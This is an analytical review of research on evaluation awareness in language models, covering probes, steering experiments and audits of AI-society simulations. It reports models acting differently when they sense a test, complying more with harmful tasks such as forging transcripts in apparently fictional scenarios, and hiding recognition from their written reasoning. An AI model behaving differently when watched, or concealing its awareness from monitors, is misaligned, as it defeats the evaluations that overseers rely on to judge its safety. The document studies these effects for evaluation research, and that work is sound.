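Li and colleagues found that whether a model takes a conversation for a test depends partly on which model wrote the replies and how the question is worded. They had six models judge ordinary conversations, each with replies written by one of the six. Every judge rated the conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 most like ordinary use. The identity of the model that wrote the replies explained 11% of the variation in ratings, although all the conversations were ordinary use. On two benchmarks of realistic work tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never pointed to a test when asked about the motivation behind the interaction, but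 nearly always did when asked about its origin. Both answers are defensible for a real task that somebody has put into a benchmark.

Li and colleagues treat a model's results on direct questions as an upper limit on its ability to recognise a test unprompted, since a model that fails to recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so by itself. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which they did not test.

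### What models write about being tested

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers have a second model read this reasoning and flag remarks such as "perhaps the user is testing me". These remarks are unprompted, since nobody has asked about a test. The method misses any recognition that the first model doesn't write down.

Such remarks are rare in some models and common in others. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, collected 3,000 responses to an honesty test from each of six open models. Depending on the model, 0.17% to 6.1% of responses showed even a weak sign of voiced awareness. By contrast, voiced awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training, according to the system card (the report its developer published with the model), which Li and colleagues cite. Heidari and colleagues mention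 an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one leading model because the model voiced awareness so often.

A fall in voiced awareness is harder to interpret than a rise. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.5 spontaneously mentioned being evaluated in 11.0% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 2.3%. When asked after the interaction, however, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Anyone who read only the models' reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was less aware.

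The remarks also differ in kind. Donnelly and colleagues separated suspicion about the user's intent, which involves a sense of being watched, from recognition of a test question, which need not. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic knowledge, 34.5% of Qwen3.5-27B's responses contained a remark that the question was from a test, and none contained suspicion that the user was testing the model. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, 14.0% of responses contained suspicion of the user and 0.5% contained a remark about a test question.

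### Looking inside the model

A model computes its reply in successive layers, and its state at each layer is a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe looks for a direction in these numbers that separates tests from ordinary use. One common method is

*direction = average activations on test prompts − average activations on ordinary prompts*

and the score of a new prompt is its position along that direction. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, used linear probes to separate real tests from ordinary prompts in Llama 3.3 70B. According to *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), the signal grows with the size of the model. Heidari and colleagues derived their direction from just 16 pairs of short prompts, which told the model that it was talking to a real user or to an AI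 evaluator. In all six models, at least one layer separated an honesty test from ordinary conversations with an AUROC above 0.7.

A probe trained to distinguish tests from conversations will use any difference between them, and the two usually look different. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes this as a central concern in the field. Devbunova trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B using the usual contrast between exam-style questions and everyday chat messages. Another model then rewrote the chat messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The probe classed 94.5% of the rewritten messages as tests, and it classed every item in a set of conversational test material as ordinary use. Rewriting the chat messages in formal academic prose had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than tone.

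Devbunova then trained a probe on all four combinations of format and purpose. Its error rate on the rewritten messages fell to 7.2%, and it flagged all the conversational test items. Devbunova concludes that this probe had learned the underlying concept. But its training and test prompts came from the same four collections, and the conversational test items were single opening lines of dialogues, which give little sign of a test. The probe may instead have learned to recognise that collection.

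Probes also agree poorly with what models write. When Heidari and colleagues compared the two prompt by prompt, the correlation stayed below 0.19 in every model and layer, and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well. But pushing the activations towards the "test" side made models mention tests more often, so the probe's direction is somewhat connected to voiced awareness, even though it doesn't predict which prompts will produce it.

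To check whether any method can detect unstated test awareness, researchers need cases where they already know whether the model has it. Donnelly and colleagues tried to create such cases by training a version of Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its reply whenever it took a prompt for a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They applied ten linear probes and two other families of methods to the activations that preceded the sign, but none reliably predicted which replies would contain it.

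Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report a more optimistic result in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description, with higher rewards for better reconstructions. They sampled 50 points in each response by Claude Opus 4.6 and counted a response as showing awareness if any description mentioned a test. By this measure, more than 5% of responses showed awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model had voiced none. The method also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations.

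The descriptions often contain false details, and on the one evaluation where the model frequently voiced awareness, the method detected less of it than was evident in the model's text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend the measure for comparing sets of prompts and warn against reading 20% as the model's degree of belief. They still see an advantage over asking the model afterwards, because a question lets it combine cues that it hadn't put together while answering. Their finding is compatible with the failures that Donnelly and colleagues report, since the methods differed and it is easier to compare signs of awareness between groups of prompts than to determine whether a model recognised a particular prompt.

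### Changing the signal and watching behaviour

None of these measures shows that awareness affects what a model does. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) tried to change the awareness in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, published as *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*. They trained probes on passages where three open models did or did not reason about being tested, then edited the weights most closely aligned with the "test" direction. Strengthening the signal in QwQ-32B raised voiced awareness on one set of prompts from 18% to 58%, and weakening it brought the figure below 1%.

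They then gave the models 150 harmful tasks, such as forging an academic transcript. Each task had two versions, one naming a real institution and the other an obviously invented one, such as "Test University". The table shows how often the models carried out the tasks.

| Model | Institution | Unaltered | Signal weakened | Signal strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Real | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
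| QwQ-32B | Invented | 69.7% | 53.0% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Real | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Invented | 37.5% | 68.0% | 42.2% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | Real | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | Invented | 20.8% | 15.4% | 40.2% |

Compliance in QwQ and Distill-Qwen rose when the test-awareness signal was strengthened and fell when it was weakened. In Qwen3, weakening the signal roughly doubled compliance. Abdelnabi and Salem infer that thoughts of being tested had been reducing Qwen3's compliance. They may be right, but strengthening the signal also raised its compliance slightly. If awareness alone restrained the model, more of it should have lowered compliance, unless the effect had already reached its limit. On two other sets of prompts, where the models wrote text instead of calling a tool, changing the signal did not noticeably affect compliance.

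The comparison with the Hawthorne effect is also looser than the published title implies. The edits changed both how often models thought someone was assessing them and how often they treated a scenario as fictitious, which are different beliefs. A person who realises that a laboratory emergency is staged has a reason not to help that is unrelated to being watched. The unaltered models already complied much more often when the institution was invented, which fits a belief that the task would have no consequences.

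### The disagreement over voiced awareness

The results of several studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether awareness matters. According to Donnelly and colleagues, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff added statements of awareness to open models' reasoning or removed them, and the answers changed little or not at all. Aranguri and Bloom found that voiced awareness often accompanies safer behaviour. Deckenbach and colleagues found that models that had learned in training how evaluations work may behave more safely even when they voice no awareness.

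These results can all be true, because they concern different links between recognition and action. When a model writes that it is being tested and refuses a request, the statement and the refusal may have the same cause inside the model. Deleting the statement would then leave the refusal in place, and training that changed the cause could produce more refusals without any mention of a test.

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) give some direct evidence for a shared cause in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They identified the units in a model whose activity differed most between sentences that voiced awareness of being tested and the surrounding reasoning, then held 5,000 of them at their usual level. This reduced the rate of voiced awareness, which had ranged from 12.6% to 51.8% depending on the model and benchmark, to 1.4%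 or less. Doing the same to randomly chosen units had little effect.

In QwQ-32B, refusals also fell, even in responses that had contained no statement about a test. The loss of these statements explained only 4–10% of the fall. Many of the units also contributed directly to refusing. When the researchers preserved that contribution, about half of the lost refusals returned while voiced awareness stayed low. A sizeable share of the fall remains unexplained and could reflect a change in unvoiced awareness or something else.

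This finding supports Knecht and colleagues' view that the text plays a small role. It also weakens the usual interpretation of steering experiments, including Abdelnabi and Salem's, because an edit meant to alter awareness may be altering refusal directly.

Some of the conflict remains, because both teams studied QwQ-32B and their results point in opposite directions. When Abdelnabi and Salem weakened the signal, the model carried out fewer harmful tasks, whereas in Feng and colleagues' experiment it refused fewer harmful requests. The teams used different tasks and changed different parts of the model, so it isn't clear what caused the discrepancy. Evidently, awareness doesn't consistently make even a single model safer. Donnelly and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, in which adding or removing reasoning about evaluation did change how often models took covert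 actions. That is harder to reconcile with Knecht and colleagues' result, since both teams edited the text. The text may matter more when a model is deciding whether to do something in secret than when it is answering a question.

A model's beliefs about the purpose of a test may also matter. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates remarks that the user is testing the model's ability to follow instructions from remarks that the user is testing its boundaries. Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often after remarks about ability. Part of this gap may come from the requests themselves, since milder requests are less likely to suggest a test of boundaries. Still, demand characteristics would produce this pattern. A model is equally aware of being tested whether it expects a grader to reward obedience or caution, so an average over both cases could show an effect in either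 direction or none.

*Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, by Montoya, Haskins and Adams, gives firmer evidence that a model's behaviour can depend on recognising a test even when its reasoning does not mention one. The study used models trained to add a particular kind of annotation to computer code more often in test-like settings. After the researchers replaced every passage of reasoning that mentioned a test, a gap between test-like and ordinary settings remained, at 7 points in one model and 65 in another. Because the researchers had trained this habit into the models, the result shows that such behaviour is possible, but not how often it occurs in ordinary models.

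### Making a test look like ordinary use

Another approach changes the prompt rather than the model. Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, took 371 role-play scenarios about honesty and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write seven more natural versions of each. They kept the version that a linear probe rated most like ordinary use. Averaged over six models, honest answers and refusals each rose by about 13 percentage points, while deceptive answers fell by about 25. Claude Opus 4.1 became much more honest without refusing more, while GPT-4.1 mostly replaced deception with refusal. The smaller of two open models from OpenAI hardly changed.

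Xiong and colleagues conclude that perceiving a test makes models more prone to deception. If the models had been behaving well for the test, more natural prompts should have made them less honest. But one sample prompt and its more natural rewrite suggest a simpler explanation. In the original, the model plays an employee who wants to spread rumours about a rival and must answer a colleague's question at lunch. In the rewrite, a user competing for a promotion asks the model what to say to the colleague. A model may agree to play a liar but decline to help a user lie, without any thought of being tested.

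The size of the changes supports the same conclusion, because behaviour changed a lot while the prompts' apparent realism rose only modestly. The share of prompts that passed the probe's threshold for ordinary use rose from 14.8% before rewriting to only 26.4% afterwards, so the probe still classified most of the new prompts as tests.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' rewrites stay closer to the original task. One keeps the data and options of a multiple-choice chemistry question but presents it as a message from someone who has just made a compound in the lab and wants to know which of the four it is. On all eleven evaluations they rewrote, their measure of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 fell or stayed level, though several differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

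*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness depended more on whether the task itself was plausible than on how realistic the surrounding scenario was. Describing an office in detail, for example, may do little to make a prompt convincing if no office worker would make the request.

### From safety tests to questionnaires and games

Few people have an everyday reason to ask an assistant to rate itself on a hundred statements or to split ten dollars with a stranger, so models probably recognise many social-science tasks as tests of some kind. The § signs in Donnelly and colleagues' experiment give a hint about which ones. When a prompt reminded the model of its habit, the sign appeared on 99.7% of the MMLU questions but only 5.0% of the HarmBench requests, a lower rate than the 14.8% for ordinary conversations. On one safety benchmark, the sign appeared 1.5% of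 the time in the original form and 18.9% in a multiple-choice version. Multiple-choice format therefore seems to make recognition more likely but not certain, and a questionnaire with numbered options might fall anywhere between these figures.

The effects on behaviour are harder to generalise because nearly all the outcomes above are refusals or harmful acts, and developers train models heavily on when to refuse. Feng and colleagues found that the same units in QwQ-32B contribute to both awareness and refusal, but this gives no reason to expect a similar link between awareness and generosity in an economic game. Their intervention also removed talk of testing without changing accuracy on tests of general ability. When a question has a correct answer and the model is already trying to give it, recognising a test may change little. Neither safety tests nor ability tests are a close model for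 personality items, which have no correct answer but often have an approved one.

The direction of any effect would presumably depend on how the model interpreted the task. It could treat a request to divide money as a reasoning problem, a test of its values or a piece of fiction, and it might also recognise the particular experiment. The invented institutions point to a risk for studies that use made-up content to prevent recall. If the new names look artificial, the model may infer that nothing real is at stake.

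When a model stands in for human respondents, removing its awareness of being tested is not always an improvement, because the respondents knew they were in a study. A prompt disguised as an ordinary chat would put the model in a different situation from theirs.

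## Classic experiments and AI-society simulations re-run with the purpose hidden

To test whether recognising a particular experiment changes a model's behaviour, researchers can run the experiment with its purpose visible and again with it hidden.

Bose tested models on PsyAgentBench, a set of classic experiments that each have a named and an unnamed version. In the named version, the prompt states which experiment the model is taking part in, such as a replication of Asch's conformity study. The unnamed version presents the same task as routine work. Bose ran each version with textbook content and with invented content, under three persona conditions (none, agreeable and disagreeable). Each of the twelve combinations has 20 repeats of 8 to 12 items. The released data contain 41,904 trials, including those from two experiments that did not work with language models.

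The table gives the results for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, when it had no persona.

| Experiment and measure | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity: share of answers that follow a wrong majority | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% | about 37% |
| Anchoring: 0 if the anchor has no influence, 1 if the estimate follows it fully | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.01 | about 0.49 |
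| Framing: difference in choosing the safe option when outcomes are gains or losses | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 | about 0.50 |
| Sunk cost: difference in continuing a project after money has gone into it | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | about 0.35 |

### Conformity on request

In the conformity task, five scripted participants write the same wrong answer into a shared transcript before the model answers. gpt-oss-120B followed them five times out of six when the experiment was named, but never in 120 trials when it wasn't. Bose also tested two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and neither followed the majority more than 0.9% of the time in any of the four versions.

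gpt-oss-120B had not misread the lines. In answers that went along with the group, it stated the correct line and then overrode it, on one occasion explaining that it was following the consensus although the right line was 15 units long. Nor was it reproducing the published statistic, since that would have meant conforming in about 37% of trials. It behaved more like someone acting out the moral of the textbook story, in which subjects give in.

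The name may have worked as an instruction. A model told that it is a participant in the Asch conformity experiment could play that part without working out the experiment's purpose. The unnamed textbook version supports this reading. It contains everything that makes Asch's experiment recognisable, including the lines and the unanimous wrong answers, but it produced no conformity. Either gpt-oss-120B did not recognise the experiment from its structure, or it did and answered correctly anyway. Bose accepts that the result shows only that the effect depends on the label, and that the wrong-name test would be needed to go further.

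Replacing Asch's familiar lines with made-up strings of symbols roughly halved the effect of the name, from 83.3% to 39.2%. Something about the lines therefore strengthened the effect, but a model that had only memorised answers to Asch's materials should not have conformed when comparing the made-up strings.

Llama's results were different with the agreeable persona. With the experiment named, the 70-billion-parameter model conformed in 46.2% of trials on Asch's lines but only 3.8% on the symbol strings, while gpt-oss-120B's rate fell only from 96.7% on the lines to 85.8% on the strings. Llama's drop would be expected if its conformity depended on familiar material, whereas gpt-oss-120B seems to have applied a more general script.

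Two things weaken this contrast. The Llama models made errors on up to 10% of the symbol tasks even with no majority present, so the new task was harder for them as well as less familiar. The agreeable persona also "values group harmony highly", which is close to an instruction to conform. The disagreeable persona, which eliminated conformity in all three models, is "comfortable disagreeing with others". Neither result is much evidence about agreeableness as a personality trait.

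### Effects that don't need the name

Anchoring showed the opposite pattern. The name made almost no difference, and the results depended on whether gpt-oss-120B had learned the answer. On general-knowledge questions, it gave the figure it had learned, and the anchor had no influence. On questions about invented commodities, it more or less returned the anchor. That may have been sensible, since the anchor was the only number available, even though it looks like an extreme bias. People are usually partly influenced by an anchor because they know a little about the quantity. Bose has not tested the model on quantities for which it has similarly partial information.

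The framing effect, like conformity, appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. In this experiment, the subject chooses between a safe option and a gamble, with the outcomes described either as gains, such as lives saved, or as losses. With the textbook story of a disease outbreak and the experiment named, gpt-oss-120B took the safe option in 99.4% of trials about gains and 37.5% of trials about losses. Without the name, it took the safe option nearly every time in both. When the experiment was named, the effect was larger with an invented story than with the outbreak, which rules out simple recall of the textbook figures. The model could still have learned that subjects in framing studies are supposed to switch, and followed that rule more freely when it had no remembered number to match. But there was only one story of each kind, so the larger effect may come from some peculiarity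 of the two stories.

Naming the sunk cost experiment produced no sunk cost effect, which is evidence that a name does not always act as an instruction. Bose calls this a clean null, but the materials made the effect easy to avoid because they state that the project has poor prospects and that abandoning it would be more cost-effective. Earlier spending would have more chance to influence the decision in a story that left the prospects open. The result shows only that the label did not override advice written into the task.

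In the group favouritism experiment, the model had to divide points between its own group and another, with the groups based on something trivial, and it refused in many trials. Without a persona, gpt-oss-120B refused 14.4% of the time when the groups were supposedly based on a preference for the painters Klee or Kandinsky, and 23.8% when the prompt also named the experiment. With nonsense groups assigned by coin flip, naming the experiment lowered refusals from 19.4% to 10.0%. The name may have made the coin-flip version look like a harmless exercise. With either persona, refusals stayed below 5%.

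When the model did answer in the named version, it favoured its own group, though less than people do. The comparison is shaky, because refusals removed a different share of trials from each condition and nobody knows how the model would have divided the points in those trials. Bose nearly missed the refusals because the software searched for straight apostrophes and the model wrote curly ones, so the software recorded the refusals as formatting errors.

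The two experiments that failed are a warning for simulations with many agents. In one, a scripted peer either did the model a favour or didn't, then asked for costly help. The agreeable persona always helped and the disagreeable one almost never did, with or without the favour, so the responses reflected the persona rather than the favour. In the other, the model had to estimate how many others shared its preference. The others were repeated samples from the same model and nearly all agreed with one another, so the model's reasonable guesses were 3.8 to 18.5 points too low. People typically guess too high. Measures that depend on the spread of opinion will go wrong when the simulated population consists of copies of one model.

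All of these results except those on conformity come from gpt-oss-120B. Bose chose it as the largest open model that the available service could run reliably at this scale, and dropped a fourth candidate because the provider kept limiting access. The choice of model matters, because the same sentence that raised conformity in gpt-oss-120B from 0% to 83.3% had no effect on either Llama model without a persona. If the other four experiments had been run only on Llama, they might have shown no framing effect, just as they showed no sunk cost effect on gpt-oss-120B.

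### Recognition and contamination can come apart

A model could fail to connect an experiment with the task at hand even if its training data contained many descriptions of that experiment, a problem known as contamination. It could also recognise the type of experiment from its structure after a researcher has replaced all the familiar content.

In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) ran separate checks on two published experiments. One was Joshua Knobe's study of intentional action, in which people read about a company chairman whose plan affects the environment as a side effect he doesn't care about. When the plan harmed the environment, 82% said he harmed it intentionally, but when it helped, only 23% said he helped intentionally. The other was the trust game, in which one player decides how much of $10 to send to a stranger, the amount sent is tripled, and the stranger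 decides how much to return.

Their score measures whether the model's data and the human data support the same conclusion about an effect. In its simplest form it is

*agreement = p(human) × p(model) + (1 − p(human)) × (1 − p(model))*

where each *p* is the probability, given the data, that the effect exists. If the human evidence is close to certain and the model's data make the effect only 30% likely, agreement is about 0.30. An effect in the wrong direction scores near zero.

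To check whether the results depended on familiar wording, Liu and colleagues paraphrased the materials in one version and replaced the names of people and places in another. Averaged over four models, agreement on Knobe's study fell from 0.968 to 0.924 with paraphrasing and 0.916 with new names. On the trust game, it fell from 0.352 to 0.321 and 0.345, respectively. After the task, they also asked two of the models whether they could name the study's authors or the type of experiment.

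| Model | Knobe's study: identified | Knobe's study: agreement with people | Trust game: identified | Trust game: agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 0.998 | 95% | 0.293 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5% | 0.997 | 65% | 0.353 |

gpt-oss-120B reproduced Knobe's result almost perfectly while identifying the study in only one run in twenty. Both models usually identified the trust game and still did not behave like the human players. Recognition was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for matching people.

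That finding is narrower than it may seem. A model that cannot name Knobe may still have learned how people respond to his story from the many discussions of it, so contamination could have affected its answers without recognition. In the trust game, a model that recognises the game might send less money, because economics textbooks explain that a selfish stranger would return nothing. Recognition would then have made the model's behaviour less like people's, and a score of agreement with people cannot distinguish this from recognition having no effect. The two checks do undermine the idea that models succeed at imitating human subjects mostly because they recognise the experiment.

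*Bias Cascade* (2026) starts from the observation that models whose social knowledge matches people's still fail to reproduce group-level experimental effects. It also cites evidence that a model may correctly describe a distribution of answers but fail to produce it over repeated calls.

### An audit of 576 simulations

Most AI-society simulations do not name a famous experiment, but their instructions may still reveal the purpose. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reports a pre-registered audit of 576 simulations from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. PIMMUR is an acronym for six requirements that the researchers drew up after a pilot review of 39 papers. The last column gives the share of simulations that met each requirement, among those with enough information to judge.

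| Principle | What it requires | Met by |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, values, personality or role | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another and not to figures supplied by the researcher | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents carry information from one round to the next | 83.5% |
| Minimal-Control | Instructions do not push agents towards the expected result | 46.7% |
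| Unawareness | Agents cannot identify the purpose of the study | 37.7% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the outcome with data on people and not only with a theoretical model | 36.1% |

Only 14 simulations met all six. The true rates are probably lower, since papers that withhold their prompts dropped out of the calculation.

To test whether models were unaware of each simulation's purpose, the audit team gave six models from 2026 the instructions and asked what they were for. Three models then judged whether the replies named the phenomenon and described how it works. The six models identified the purpose in 65.2% of cases, ranging from 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 72.0% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The rate varied more by type of simulation than by model. It was 95% for bargaining games, where one agent divides a sum with another, 63% for coordination games, which include the naming game, and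 25% for open-ended societies, in which agents go about a simulated daily life.

The pilot review used older models such as GPT-4o and found a rate of 50.8%. *The PIMMUR Principles* attributes the increase to more capable models and concludes that these are less suitable as subjects. That may be right, but the pilot covered a different and much smaller set of papers, so the difference between the two rates may not be due to capability alone. Running the older models on the new set of papers would isolate the effect of capability.

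The question was also leading. The models were told to work out whether the instructions replicate a social experiment and to "name the social phenomenon that the user is studying on you". This wording reveals that there is a study, that the model is its subject and that the phenomenon has a name. Agents in a simulation get none of these hints. The 65.2% therefore measures how often models can infer the purpose when asked, which may be much higher than how often agents infer it unprompted. As with test detection in general, a model that recognises the purpose may not act on it.

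There is no comparable figure for humans either. Many of Mummolo and Peterson's survey respondents also guessed the hypothesis, with little sign that this distorted their answers. Many people could probably say what a public goods game was about after reading its full instructions.

The verdicts on leading instructions are even less reliable. The six models judged that 50.6% of prompts steered agents towards the expected behaviour, but GPT-5.6 flagged 72% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 27%. On 33 simulations that people also judged, the models' average agreement with the human verdict was 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some models flagged any assigned personality, which the human judges considered a normal way to give agents different characters.

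Other researchers have begun to use the list. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a simulation of the funders, companies and regulators around AI testing, checks its own design against the six principles. Its prompts for model providers don't mention that a regulator may intervene, so a provider finds out only from the consequences. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show what the agents have guessed.

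### Five simulations run again

The audit team also reran five published simulations with their original instructions and with revised ones. They chose studies that had released complete code, made claims about human behaviour, and broken the rule on leading instructions or the rule on awareness.

| Simulation | What the re-run changed | Original design | Revised design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | Dropped an instruction to show confirmation bias | 56.1% of agents believed the story at the end | 32.8% |
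| Telephone game | Dropped an instruction to be accurate | Messages drifted more slowly | Messages drifted faster |
| Social balance | Added personalities and conversation, and stopped stating who liked whom | 60.7% of groups balanced | 34.4% |
| Herd effect | Replaced a list of other agents' answers with a conversation | Odds of switching 1.54 times as high as in the revised design | Switching less common |
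| Network growth | Added personalities and conversation, and hid how many friends each agent had | Exponent of 1.90 | Exponent of 2.13, no reliable difference |

#### Two tests of instructions

The first two rows have little to do with awareness. In the fake-news simulation, 30 agents discussed a false story over 20 rounds. The original prompt told them that people often favor information that fits what they already believe (confirmation bias) and that they should do the same. Agents repeated this instruction in their reasoning and accepted the story. Without the instruction, agents more often wrote that they wanted independent verification. Also without it, nearly all the runs with scientific falsehoods, such as one about hurricanes at the equator, ended in general disbelief within five rounds.

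The fall of 23 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 11.5 to 35.1. The reported test statistic implies a much smaller p-value than the reported 0.011, but the difference is significant either way. A larger concern is that the 18 runs per condition used only six news stories. The result held up when the team reworded the prompts, with a fall of 16 points. This is good evidence that the instruction produced much of the belief that the original study had attributed to a social process, although about a third of the agents still believed the story without the instruction.

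In the telephone game, 15 agents passed a message along a chain. The original prompt asked each agent to retell it "as accurately as possible", and the revised prompt left those words out. With the revised prompt, similarity to the starting message fell faster, by an estimated 0.011 more per retelling on a scale where identical meaning scores 1. *The PIMMUR Principles* lists message decay among the effects that vanish or reverse under its rules, but its own data show the decay getting stronger. The instruction to be accurate had been suppressing a human-like effect. Results from the revised prompt did not differ significantly from those from a prompt asking for inaccuracy, but the estimated difference was uncertain and fairly large, so this is weak evidence that the two prompts have similar effects.

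#### Social balance and the share due to awareness

The social balance simulation comes closest to testing recognition. Fritz Heider proposed in 1946 that people are uncomfortable when their friendships conflict, as when two of their friends hate each other, and that they adjust their feelings until the conflict is resolved. A group of three is balanced if all three like one another or if two friends share an enemy. A later version of the theory also counts three mutual enemies as balanced.

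In the original design, by Cisneros-Velarde, an agent read how it felt about each of two other agents and how one of them felt about the other. It then had to say whether its new opinion would be positive or negative. Anyone who has taken a course in social psychology might recognise Heider's balance theory in that question, and all six of the 2026 models did. Agents in the transparent version also cited the theory when explaining their choices, without being asked about the study. This shows recognition during the task, which the audit's question could not. It doesn't prove that the theory determined the choice, since a model can mention a theory that fits an answer it would have given anyway.

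The team ran Llama 3 70B ten times from each of the 64 possible patterns of liking and disliking among three agents. The share of balanced outcomes fell from 60.7% to 34.4% in the revised design, but that design changed several things at once. Agents received names and personalities, described their opinions in free text that a program scored as positive or negative, and had to infer from five rounds of group conversation how the others felt about each other.

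A further experiment introduced the changes in steps. Conversation and free text alone made almost no difference. The variant with personalities produced a fall of 14 points, and the variant with the purpose hidden produced a fall of 26. The paper calls these variants "incremental", which suggests that each step kept the previous changes. The confidence intervals fit this reading, since the interval for the 26-point fall (20.9 to 31.9 points) is nearly the same as the one for the whole revision (21.0 to 31.6). If so, personalities account for 14 points and hiding the purpose for the remaining 12. If the team instead tested each change by itself, hiding the purpose could account for nearly the whole fall. The share due to awareness is therefore between 12 and 26 points, with the lower figure more likely.

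Even 12 points may overstate the effect of hiding the theory, because the team hid it by hiding the relationships. An agent that doesn't know its two friends hate each other has no reason to take sides, so some of the fall could come from this missing information. *Bias Cascade* cites research in which the way information reached agents shaped group outcomes more than their communication did. A cleaner design would tell agents exactly who likes whom but bury it in, say, a long account of an office quarrel, then ask for something other than a positive or negative opinion.

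The scoring program may also have contributed to the fall. Three people have six feelings toward one another, and the program must read all six correctly for a balanced group to register as balanced. If it misread one feeling in ten, about 47% of balanced groups would fail to register. Free text by itself had almost no effect, which suggests that the error was small, but opinions formed in a real conversation may be more mixed, and harder to score, than opinions that restate a label from the prompt.

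Balance did not vanish either, contrary to *The PIMMUR Principles*. Agents who had to work things out by talking ended up balanced 34.4% of the time, while only 5 of the 64 possible patterns (8%) are balanced if feelings must be mutual, as the definition above implies. This doesn't necessarily mean the agents were following Heider. A model that tends to like everybody would also produce many balanced groups, because three friends are balanced by definition.

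#### Herds and networks

In the herd simulation, GPT-4o mini answered multiple-choice questions and could then change its answers. In the original design, by Cho, Guntuku and Ungar, the model saw a list of other agents' answers. In the revised design, it talked with agents that favoured a particular answer and had to infer their opinion from what they wrote. The odds of switching were 1.54 times as high after a list as after a conversation, so if half the answers changed after a conversation, about 61% would change after a list.

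*The PIMMUR Principles* attributes the difference partly to recognition, arguing that a list of other people's answers looks like a classic conformity study. But a list is also a clearer signal than a four-turn conversation, and the questions included 198 difficult science questions, on which an uncertain model has good reason to follow others who seem to know. In Bose's unnamed conformity task, the wrong answers were just as explicit but the right answer was obvious, and none of the models was swayed much. An explicit majority is evidently not enough to make a model conform. Its effect may depend more on how sure the model is of its own answer than on how closely the set-up resembles Asch's.

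The network simulation is the clearest case of an outcome that persisted when the purpose was hidden. In the original, by De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia, agents joined a network one at a time and chose whom to befriend after reading how many friends everyone had. A few agents became very popular. Researchers call newcomers' preference for members who already have many connections preferential attachment, and they describe the resulting distribution of connections with an exponent. The revised design hid the numbers of friends, and newcomers chatted with every member before choosing. The exponent changed from 1.90 to 2.13, but the confidence interval for the difference, −0.37 to 0.84, includes zero.

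So hiding the clue to the theory left the shape of the network largely unchanged. But the process that produced it must have been different, because agents could not prefer popular members without knowing who was popular. Perhaps some agents made a good impression on everyone. The networks were also small, with 300 agents against 2,500 in the original, because every newcomer had to talk to every member. At that size, a real difference in the exponent could go undetected.

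### How far recognition explains the results

In the first four re-runs, the agents ran on GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o mini, but the judgements about awareness came from models released in 2026. GPT-3.5 may not have recognised a purpose that is obvious to GPT-5.6. Social balance is the only case in which the agents' own explanations show that they had recognised the theory. The 65.2% therefore doesn't estimate the share of published findings that depend on recognition. It isn't a reliable upper limit either, because a model might act on a familiar pattern that it cannot name.

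A closer test would sort the runs of a single simulation by whether the agents had recognised it. Orne did something similar with people in 1959, and *The PIMMUR Principles* reports that the effect he was looking for appeared only in subjects who could state the hypothesis. None of the five re-runs includes this comparison. The audit team suggests another approach, using models trained only on old text, such as Talkie-13B, whose training data should contain nothing about later experiments. Training data ending in 1950 would exclude Asch's line experiments but might include Heider's 1946 paper. Such models are also small, so a failure to show an effect could simply reflect a lack of ability.

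These results partly support both sides of the naming-game dispute. gpt-oss-120B's behaviour in the Asch task shows that a model told which experiment it is in may produce the expected result, as Barrie and Törnberg feared. The trust game supports Ashery and colleagues' reply that a model can identify a game without reproducing its usual outcome. However, players in the naming game aren't told its name, and gpt-oss-120B did not conform when the Asch experiment wasn't named, even with Asch's own materials.

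The evidence that leading instructions can produce a collective result is fairly strong, at least for older models, because deleting one instruction from the fake-news simulation cut reported belief by two-fifths. The evidence that recognizing the experiment affects results is weaker, since it comes mainly from a fall of 12 to 26 points in groups of three agents, all running on Llama 3 70B. An unknown part of that fall may have occurred because the agents had less information about each other.

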